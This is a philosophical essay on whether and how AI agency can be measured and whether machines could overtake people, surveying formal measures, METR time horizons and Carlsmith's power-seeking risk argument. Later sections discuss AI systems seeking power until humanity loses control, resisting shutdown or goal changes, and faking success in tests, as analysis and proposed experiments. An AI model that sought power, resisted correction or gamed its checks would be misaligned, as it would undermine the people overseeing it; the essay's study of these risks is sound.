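Several researchers have tried to give agency, or something close to it, a number. In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. To do this, we rank every possible outcome by the system's preferences and count those at least as good as the one it brought about. Its optimisation power, in bits, is:

−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of possible outcomes)

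Suppose there are 1,024 ways to lay out a garden, and a gardener ends up with her fourth favourite. Counting her own, four layouts are at least as good as hers. That is 1 in 256, so she scores 8 bits (2⁸ = 256). Her favourite would score 10 bits, the maximum for this garden. Each additional bit halves the share of layouts that are at least as good as hers.

This formula needs only a ranking, so it avoids comparing how strongly two agents want something. But like the count of questions that a plan settles, it depends on how finely we divide the options. If we count every change in a pebble's position as a new layout, the gardener's score changes, although she has done the same work. The formula also gives high scores to things that are not agents. In 2018, the AI researcher Daniel Filan gave the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water inside a bottle when the water could have gone almost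 anywhere else.

Even for real agents, the score mixes competence with power. The same gardener will get closer to her favourite layout with a mechanical digger than with a spoon.

### Counting options

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. It ignores what an agent wants and measures how much difference its actions could make to what it later senses. They took the mathematics from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can get through it. Here the agent's actions are the message and its own later sensor readings are what arrives:

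empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later readings), over all ways of choosing the actions

I stands for mutual information, which is how much we would learn, on average, about the agent's actions from the readings. Suppose an agent can only flip a light switch and look at the lamp. If the switch always works, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, because we can tell from the lamp which of the two positions it chose. If someone has cut the wire, the agent has none. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, the agent has about 0.53 bits.

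In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. An agent with two choices at each of ten steps can reach at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

Suppose an engineer improves a machine so that it can reach 1,024,000,000 states instead of 1,024. Its empowerment rises from 10 bits to log₂ 1,024,000,000, which is about 29.9 bits. This change is a millionfold increase in options and about a threefold increase in empowerment, so someone who says that the machine has become a million times more agentic in this sense could equally well say three times.

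The best argument for using bits is that they can be added. If a woman has 1,024 options in one room and 1,024 in another, and the rooms don't affect each other, she has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 combinations. In bits, that is 10 + 10 = 20. Empowerment can therefore be added as lengths can, even though there is no obvious way to add two agents. The argument isn't conclusive, because we could just as consistently count the options themselves and multiply when we combine two sets.

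Enormous multiples are also possible when empowerment is measured in bits. An agent with 1,024 options has 10 bits of empowerment, and a million times that is 10 million bits, the size of a 1.25-megabyte file. Anyone who can set every bit of such a file as she likes, given enough time, has a million times that agent's empowerment. Like the operator of the power station, she isn't a million times as much an agent as a result.

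Empowerment measures power. If a guard locks a prisoner in her cell, the prisoner's empowerment falls, but she is as much an agent as before. Empowerment also does not depend on how well an agent chooses, because it measures what the agent's actions could do. A machine that acts at random has the same empowerment as one that thinks carefully, if both have the same body and are in the same place.

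### Predicting a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the extent that assuming it has them helps us predict what it will do. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much that assumption improves prediction over random guessing.

They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at the left or the right end, with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To find its MEG, we first imagine a mouse that wants cheese but makes mistakes, and is otherwise as random as possible. We then adjust how reliable the imagined mouse is until it predicts the real one as well as it can, which happens at 80 per cent. The quality of the prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse really did:

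0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Tossing a coin would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms, so 0.69 nats is 1 bit. For a series of decisions, the general formula is:

MEG = the maximum average of Σ [ln p(choice made) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

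The sum covers all the decisions, p is the probability that the imagined agent would make the same choice, and the maximum is over how reliable we suppose that agent to be.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a million leaves its MEG unchanged, as it should. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Less intuitively, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because someone who knew about the cheese could predict its movements perfectly.

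For any fixed set of decisions, the maximum MEG score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so it rises with the number of decisions. A mouse that made a million such choices without an error would score a million times as much as a mouse that made one, but it needn't be any more set on finding cheese. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, and that evidence can increase while the pursuit itself stays the same. Similarly, a thousand heads in a row are stronger evidence than ten that a coin is biased, but the coin's bias doesn't change between tosses. If we correct for the number of decisions by dividing each score by its maximum, no system can score more than 1.

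Their experiments show a similar effect in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a program has to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, a program that still played perfectly got a lower score for pursuing it, because a system that wasn't pursuing the goal would have been more likely to reach it by accident.

The score also depends on what MEG compares the assumption of a goal with. A thermostat that always switches the heating the right way gets the highest score available for its two options, because the comparison is with a coin toss and not with the one-line rule about 20 °C. And if a goal can be about a system's own actions, any fully predictable system scores the maximum, because we can always say that it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure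 a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

### How hard a model tries

If a student fails an exam, she may have lacked the ability, or she may not have made the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier work on AI often ran these together. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the capabilities it has:

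goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

Suppose that two blocks stacked at random make a tower 15 cm tall on average, and that a model able to build one up to 18 cm tall builds one of 17 cm. The model's score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

The difficult part is finding out what a model could do at its best. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading was slightly wrong, so it had to measure repeatedly to be sure. In a separate test, they asked the model only to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks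 it judged tallest. This gave them the result the model should have achieved. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with interruptions and actions that went wrong.

The tests covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most of the models fell short of a full score, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't, and built a worse tower than it could have.

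The scores reflected more than ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was its only task, but it did no better than the other models on the larger task. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its capabilities allowed.

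This evidence is now old for this field. Everitt and colleagues left out the then-available models that reasoned at length before answering, because these kept making up the simulated world's responses. The method also assumes that a small task requires less motivation than a large one.

A full score is 1, and anything higher would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities. So a machine could at most equal a person who was doing her best, and even a very weak machine could do that. Of all these measures, this one seems closest to capturing a property of the agent itself, since it sets aside both skill and power. But it measures effort towards a goal that someone else has set. A clerk who does the minimum at work to save her energy for the evening isn't less of an agent than her keener colleague. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about models, which may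 have learned in training to keep their answers short.

Looking inside a system might help to separate these cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are tools for reading information from a model's internal activity, to see whether the model represents what matters for its goal. This could distinguish a model that has lost track of its goal from one that still represents the goal but can't reach it.

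Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also want to look beyond behaviour, because even the best poker player can lose with bad cards. They divide systems into three classes. Class I systems react to inputs and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but always process information by the same rules. In Class III systems, the rules change as a result of what the system has done. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them need be. Their theory therefore treats agency as an ability but sets a threshold for having it. A chain of levers and marbles stays in Class I however many parts it has, so making a machine more complicated need not bring it any closer to agency.

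### The length of a task

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a simpler measure called the time horizon. Its researchers find out how long tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people. They then give the tasks to a model and estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

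METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. The comparison is rough because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also says that its present tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it doesn't regard the figures it published in June as robust.

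Time has a ratio scale, so a millionfold increase in time horizon has a clear meaning. A system that started at GPT-4's level would then have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 58,000 hours, or 29 working years of 2,000 hours each. The table compares this with what a millionfold increase would take on the other measures.

| Measure | Starting score | What a million times that score would take | What the score mostly reflects |
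|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 10 bits | Achieving the best of 2^10,000,000 outcomes | Competence and power together |
| Empowerment | 10 bits | Free choice of every bit in a 1.25-megabyte file | Power |
| MEG | 0.69 nats, for one faultless choice between two options | A million such choices | Evidence of a goal |
| Goal-directedness as Everitt and colleagues define it | 0.5 | Impossible, because the maximum is 1 | Effort |
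| Time horizon | 3.5 minutes | Even odds on tasks of 29 working years | Competence |

The time horizon is hard to extend far beyond human ability, because it measures tasks by how long people take to do them, and nobody could time a person on a task of a million working years. A longer horizon is also most naturally read as a sign of greater competence, not greater agency, just as a surgeon is more skilled than a student without being more of an agent.

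A defender of the capability view can answer that competence at long tasks is itself part of agency, but must then give up the idea that agency is a single quantity, because these measures can move in opposite directions. A prisoner may become more skilled and more determined while her empowerment stays close to zero.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that we can only say whether a system is an agent, or measure its agency, relative to a frame of reference. We have to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which events count as its own doing, which goal to judge it by, and what counts as adapting. Suppose a woman sets her thermostat to 20 °C. The goal comes from outside the system if the system is just the thermostat, but from inside if it is the whole household, including her. We face the same choice of boundary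 when we ask, as Ngo did, whether the process that trains a program is part of the agent.

If Abel and colleagues are right, a question such as "how much agency does this machine have?" has no answer until someone specifies a frame. The formal measures support this view to some extent, because the gardener's score depends on which layouts we count as different, and the mouse's score depends on whether we thought of the cheese as a possible goal.

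Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of the system. That doesn't seem to follow, because speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h, she is moving relative to the train and the seated passengers aren't. Relative to the track, she is moving at 105 km/h and they are moving at 100. Everyone can agree on these figures.

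The comparison with speed does raise a problem for claims about multiples. Relative to the track, the walker is only 5 per cent faster than the seated passengers, while relative to the train no multiple of their speed would equal hers, because theirs is zero. If agency is like this, "a million times more agentic" could be true in one frame and false in another. Agency has no frame as obvious as the ground is for speed on a road, so anyone who makes the claim would have to name the frame and explain why it is the one that matters.

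### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle, who follow Ahearn in denying that agency is a measurable quantity, would say that all these researchers are wrong to look for it in the machine alone. They object that Chan and colleagues avoid defining agency but still describe it as increasing, as though a machine could have it on its own. They think this comes naturally to people who train models by reducing a single number, but that it treats a difference in kind as a difference in amount.

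Timaite and Castelle prefer an account by the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, to design it for a purpose, and to anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns how others treat the behaviour, such as whether they praise or blame someone for it, regard her as entitled to do it, or hold her to an obligation. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent that AI researchers published between 1993 and 1997. All six covered control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability.

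The omission matters because you can't tell who is accountable by examining only the machine. Suppose a program books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day. Its owner may blame the program, the company that made it, or herself for trusting it, and a court may disagree with her. Timaite and Castelle worry that companies will encourage people to see programs as agents so that the programs get the blame. They want regulators to decide which systems may act in which settings and who is accountable for them, much as California has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars.

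One reply is that a status and an ability can exist side by side. A driving licence is a status, and no examination of a woman's brain would reveal whether she has one. But the examiner who passed her tested a real ability, which she would keep if the state took her licence away. Similarly, if everyone stopped treating a program as an agent, it would still book flights and its time horizon would be the same. Chan and colleagues, who agree that people must remain responsible for what machines do, add that if we rule out agency in machines from the start, we won't recognise when we are giving up our own agency to them.

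Timaite and Castelle could accept that the program's abilities are real and measurable, but deny that "agency" is the right name for them. The disagreement would then be partly about a word, but the choice of word matters because calling a program an agent affects whom people blame when it goes wrong.

Even a status can involve large numbers. A company might allow a junior clerk to spend £1 without approval and a purchasing program to spend £1 million. The program's spending authority would then be a million times the clerk's. But the company could swap the two limits without changing the clerk or the program, and if the money went missing, it could hold only the clerk to account.

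## Whether people could be overtaken if agency is not a quantity

The purchasing program with the £1 million limit decides far more about what its company buys than the junior clerk does, whether it is more of an agent than she is, less of one, or not an agent at all. This matters for the last step of the argument against exceeding agency, which goes from "nothing can be a million times more an agent than a human is" (step 4) to "agency is not something in which machines could overtake people" (step 5). Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 alone, because a machine could rank above people without being any definite number of times above them. If the categorical view is right, all agents are agents to the same degree, which closes the gap and makes step 5 true. But step 5 may still be less reassuring than it sounds, because machines could decide far more than people do without being agents to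 a greater degree.

A machine overtaking people could mean that it has more agency than they do, which is impossible according to step 5. It could also mean that the machine gets its way when its aims conflict with theirs, or that it decides more of what happens than they do. People who worry about machines usually have this second meaning in mind, and step 5 doesn't address it.

Suppose two sisters play chess every evening and the elder always wins. Both want to win, and both choose their moves for reasons, though the younger chooses badly. On the categorical view they are equally agents, and the younger still loses every game. To get from the categorical view to the conclusion that machines won't prevail over people, someone would need an argument like this:

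1. No machine could be more of an agent than a person is.
2. One agent can regularly prevail over another only by being more of an agent.
3. So no machine could regularly prevail over people.

The sisters are a counterexample to the second premise. The winner may not even need to be an agent. The Spectator reports that a chess program called LeelaKnightOdds beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura by 14 points to 2 in a series of fast online games, despite starting each game without one of its knights. Many philosophers would deny that the program is an agent, and nobody thinks it is more of one than Nakamura.

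The winner doesn't have to be better in every respect either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, judged that White was winning. Such blind spots rarely help its human opponents.

Prevailing in a conflict is also different from deciding more of what happens. Suppose a town council lets a program time the traffic lights, schedule the buses and choose which roads to repair. Even if the residents like the results and no aims conflict, they now decide less about their town than they used to. A chess program can win every game without deciding anything beyond the board. An earthquake also affects a town, but it doesn't select one result over another, so it would be odd to say it had overtaken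 the residents. The second reading therefore requires a system that selects among options, but that system need not be more of an agent than people are.

### Pace, copies and skill

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a greater-than-human intelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third form, a quality superintelligence, as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

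Speed is the easiest to multiply. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) quotes Bostrom as saying that a copy of a human brain running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, since a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, or 8.8 hours at that speed.

Suppose someone made such a copy of the younger sister's brain. It would have her beliefs, desires and intentions, and left to itself it would think the thoughts she would have had, in the same order. The copy doesn't seem to be more of an agent than she is, and even a defender of the graded view could agree. But if the copy and the elder sister argued about who should inherit a house, the copy would have more than eleven days to think about each second of the conversation. It could study inheritance law before the elder sister finished her sentence. It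 would still have to wait for letters, builders and judges, which would seem extremely slow to it. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind might partly avoid this problem by being very small or living in a virtual world.

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, points out that artificial minds are easy to copy and that each copy can start with everything its predecessors knew. People, by contrast, have to train every new surgeon from the beginning. If one program can check a contract, a million copies can check a million contracts at once. Each copy is exactly as much an agent as the original, but together they could do the work of a profession.

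Extra copies help most when a task divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5* says that someone working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. A commenter on the summary adds that there may be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers now as in Mozart's day, but there aren't 1,000 Mozarts. He thinks the same is true of science, and blames the way it is organised. Another commenter replies that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. A million well-organised copies could achieve far more than a million people do now if the first commenter is right, but they would still face the harder problems if the second is.

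Skill, or quality, is different because nobody knows how to multiply it by a number. *Superintelligence 5* compares being more intelligent with being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Unlike "twice as fast" or "twice as many", "twice as good" has no clear meaning. Yet a difference in quality may matter most, since a chimpanzee could not design a bridge even with more time or the help of more chimpanzees.

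Defenders of the graded view would count greater skill at planning as greater agency, and defenders of the categorical view would not. But they could still agree about what a quality superintelligence would do and who would win.

### A risk argument without amounts of agency

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a detailed argument that machines might take power from people. It concerns systems with three properties:

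- advanced capabilities, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy
- agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world
- strategic awareness, which means having models good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people

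In simplified form, the argument is that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that people will be tempted to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, of more than a trillion dollars in total.
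5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Each step assumes the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

None of the steps compares how much agency machines and people have. The definition of advanced capabilities does compare machines with people, but only by how well they perform certain tasks. Agentic planning is a condition that a system has to meet, and Carlsmith makes it fairly easy to meet. AlphaZero meets it, while thermostats and bottle caps don't. Carlsmith thinks that systems can resemble human planners to different degrees, but his argument requires only that the resemblance be close enough.

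So a defender of the categorical view could accept all six steps. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute something else, such as the claim about incentives. Carlsmith himself mentions that many useful tasks, including translation, may not require a system that plans.

Whether a system has the minimum of agency does matter to the argument. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system that plans could work out what its opponents were going to do and prevent it.

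Carlsmith is more cautious about a popular analogy with other species. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth, and some writers conclude that machines more intelligent than people could control our fate as we control the fate of chimpanzees. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can influence how they build machines. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee that one being will prevail over another, though one may still prevail when both have equal agency.

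Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean only better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. Intelligence in this sense has many aspects, but he argues that one being can still have more of it than another, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though houses differ in many ways. This works when one thing is better in nearly every way that matters. It wouldn't settle whether a damp mansion is better than a dry cottage, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such close cases. He also lets readers replace the word "intelligence" with the list of abilities.

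Dung's condition for higher agency allows the same kind of clear comparison. But Carlsmith's example fits the categorical view just as well, since a mansion may be much better to live in than a shack without being any more of a dwelling.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor says that comparing machines with people in this way leaves out most of what matters about people. She takes "superhuman" to mean "human, but more so." Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves, hopes and doubts more deeply than we do, as well as being stronger. Cheetahs and aeroplanes travel faster than any person can run, but nobody calls them superhuman. In her view, today's AI systems are like the aeroplane, because they feel nothing and have no sense of their place in the world.

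At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked Yoshua Bengio, who later proposed Scientist AI, how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio asked whether she thought her brain was not a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. But Vallor accepts that the brain might be a kind of computer. She objects that Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks", and says that playing with your child is not a task with an efficient solution.

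Vallor's objection is strongest against the first reading of "overtake". If human agency involves caring about things, a machine that cares about nothing doesn't have more of it, however many tasks it does well. The Contraptions web essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* goes further and calls attributing "super" versions of human traits, such as intentionality, to machines a kind of philosophical nonsense. If that is right, denying that a machine could have super-intentionality may be as meaningless as asserting it.

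The objection is much weaker against the second reading. A cheetah can catch a person even though it isn't a superhuman runner. Vallor doesn't claim otherwise, and she agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to put powerful, unreliable AI in charge of critical infrastructure and that governments need to control it better. She thinks people can make this case without the word "superhuman".

Her essay also suggests one way that talk of machines overtaking people could help make it happen. Vallor worries that this talk leads people to see themselves as slow, inefficient machines. A teacher who came to see her judgement of a pupil as a poor version of a program's prediction might stop using her own judgement. The program would then decide more about the pupil's education, although it hadn't won any conflict and might not be better at judging pupils.

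### Whether a machine has to want anything

Carlsmith's argument depends on predicting what planning systems will do, and someone could object that these predictions assume the machines really want things. "Consciousness Still Matters", an essay in The Hinternet, makes this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether Stockfish "wants" to win at chess is between you and your dictionary. The essayist replies that it "matters predictively" whether a machine wants anything or becomes conscious. He accuses AI's most excited commentators of retreating from the bold claim that machines will form hostile intentions to the safer claim that it makes no difference whether they do.

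In *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that when they say an AI wants something, they mean that it will behave as though it does, by steering reliably towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It may or may not have feelings. You can predict that Stockfish will defend its king if you know only that it reliably finds moves that lead to winning positions.

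*The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, explains why such behaviour is common in animals. Animals that followed general strategies for pursuing outcomes could get past a wider range of obstacles, so more of them survived. Training could favour general strategies in machines for the same reason. A sceptic can reply that in animals these strategies may have come with feelings, so evolution doesn't show that the strategies would work as well without feelings.

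Carlsmith similarly writes as though the systems he discusses really plan, and says that any difference between really planning and behaving just like a planner is "not a predictively relevant one". But he adds that this is true by hypothesis, because he has chosen to discuss only systems that resemble planners closely enough for the predictions to work. This is a reasonable way to define a topic, but it leaves open whether a machine that has behaved like a planner so far will keep doing so in a new situation.

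Real wanting might make a difference in unfamiliar situations. A mother who wants to see her daughter will look for another route if the trains stop, and may walk if the roads close too. A machine that had only learned to imitate people with goals might do the same in familiar cases but give up, or do something irrelevant, in an unfamiliar one. Also, if machines have no goals of their own because nothing is at stake for them, perhaps they will not resist being switched off.

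Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats supports part of this. Before the rats came to dislike the pellets, a rat that pressed the lever to get them could have behaved identically to one that pressed it out of habit. So we can't always predict what an animal will do from its past behaviour alone, and it can help to know whether it was pursuing an outcome. But the two rats differ in how their behaviour is organised, and the difference shows up as soon as circumstances change. Yudkowsky and Soares include adapting to such changes in what they mean by "wants", so their account already allows for this difference.

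The disagreement is therefore about whether anything else matters, such as consciousness. Wanting and being conscious may not be closely connected, though the Hinternet essay treats them as if they were. A machine could really want something without feeling anything if a desire is a disposition to act, or if, as Schroeder holds, it is a way of treating something as a reward. Several writers also think that great intelligence is possible without experience. Schneider says in *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness* that a brilliant superintelligence "could be experientially empty", and *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, recommends accepting that AI systems have intelligent capabilities while denying that they are conscious. If they are right, a machine with no experiences could still prevail over people.

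To find out whether consciousness matters for prediction, researchers would need a conscious system and a non-conscious one that behave alike in familiar situations. They could then block each system's usual way of reaching its goal, offer it a way to look successful without succeeding, or give it a chance to stop someone from changing its goal. If both systems responded the same way, that would be evidence that organised behaviour is enough for prediction. If only the conscious one kept pursuing its goal, the essayist would have a strong case that consciousness matters.

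The researchers would also have to decide which system was conscious without looking at how the systems behaved in these tests. Otherwise they could call whichever system persisted the one with real desires. Schneider suggests looking to physics for a sign of consciousness, because she thinks brains hold an experience together in a way that conventional computers do not. On her theory, researchers could compare a program on ordinary chips with a similar one on hardware that works more like a brain. If the two behaved differently, the researchers would still have to rule out other features of the hardware as the cause.
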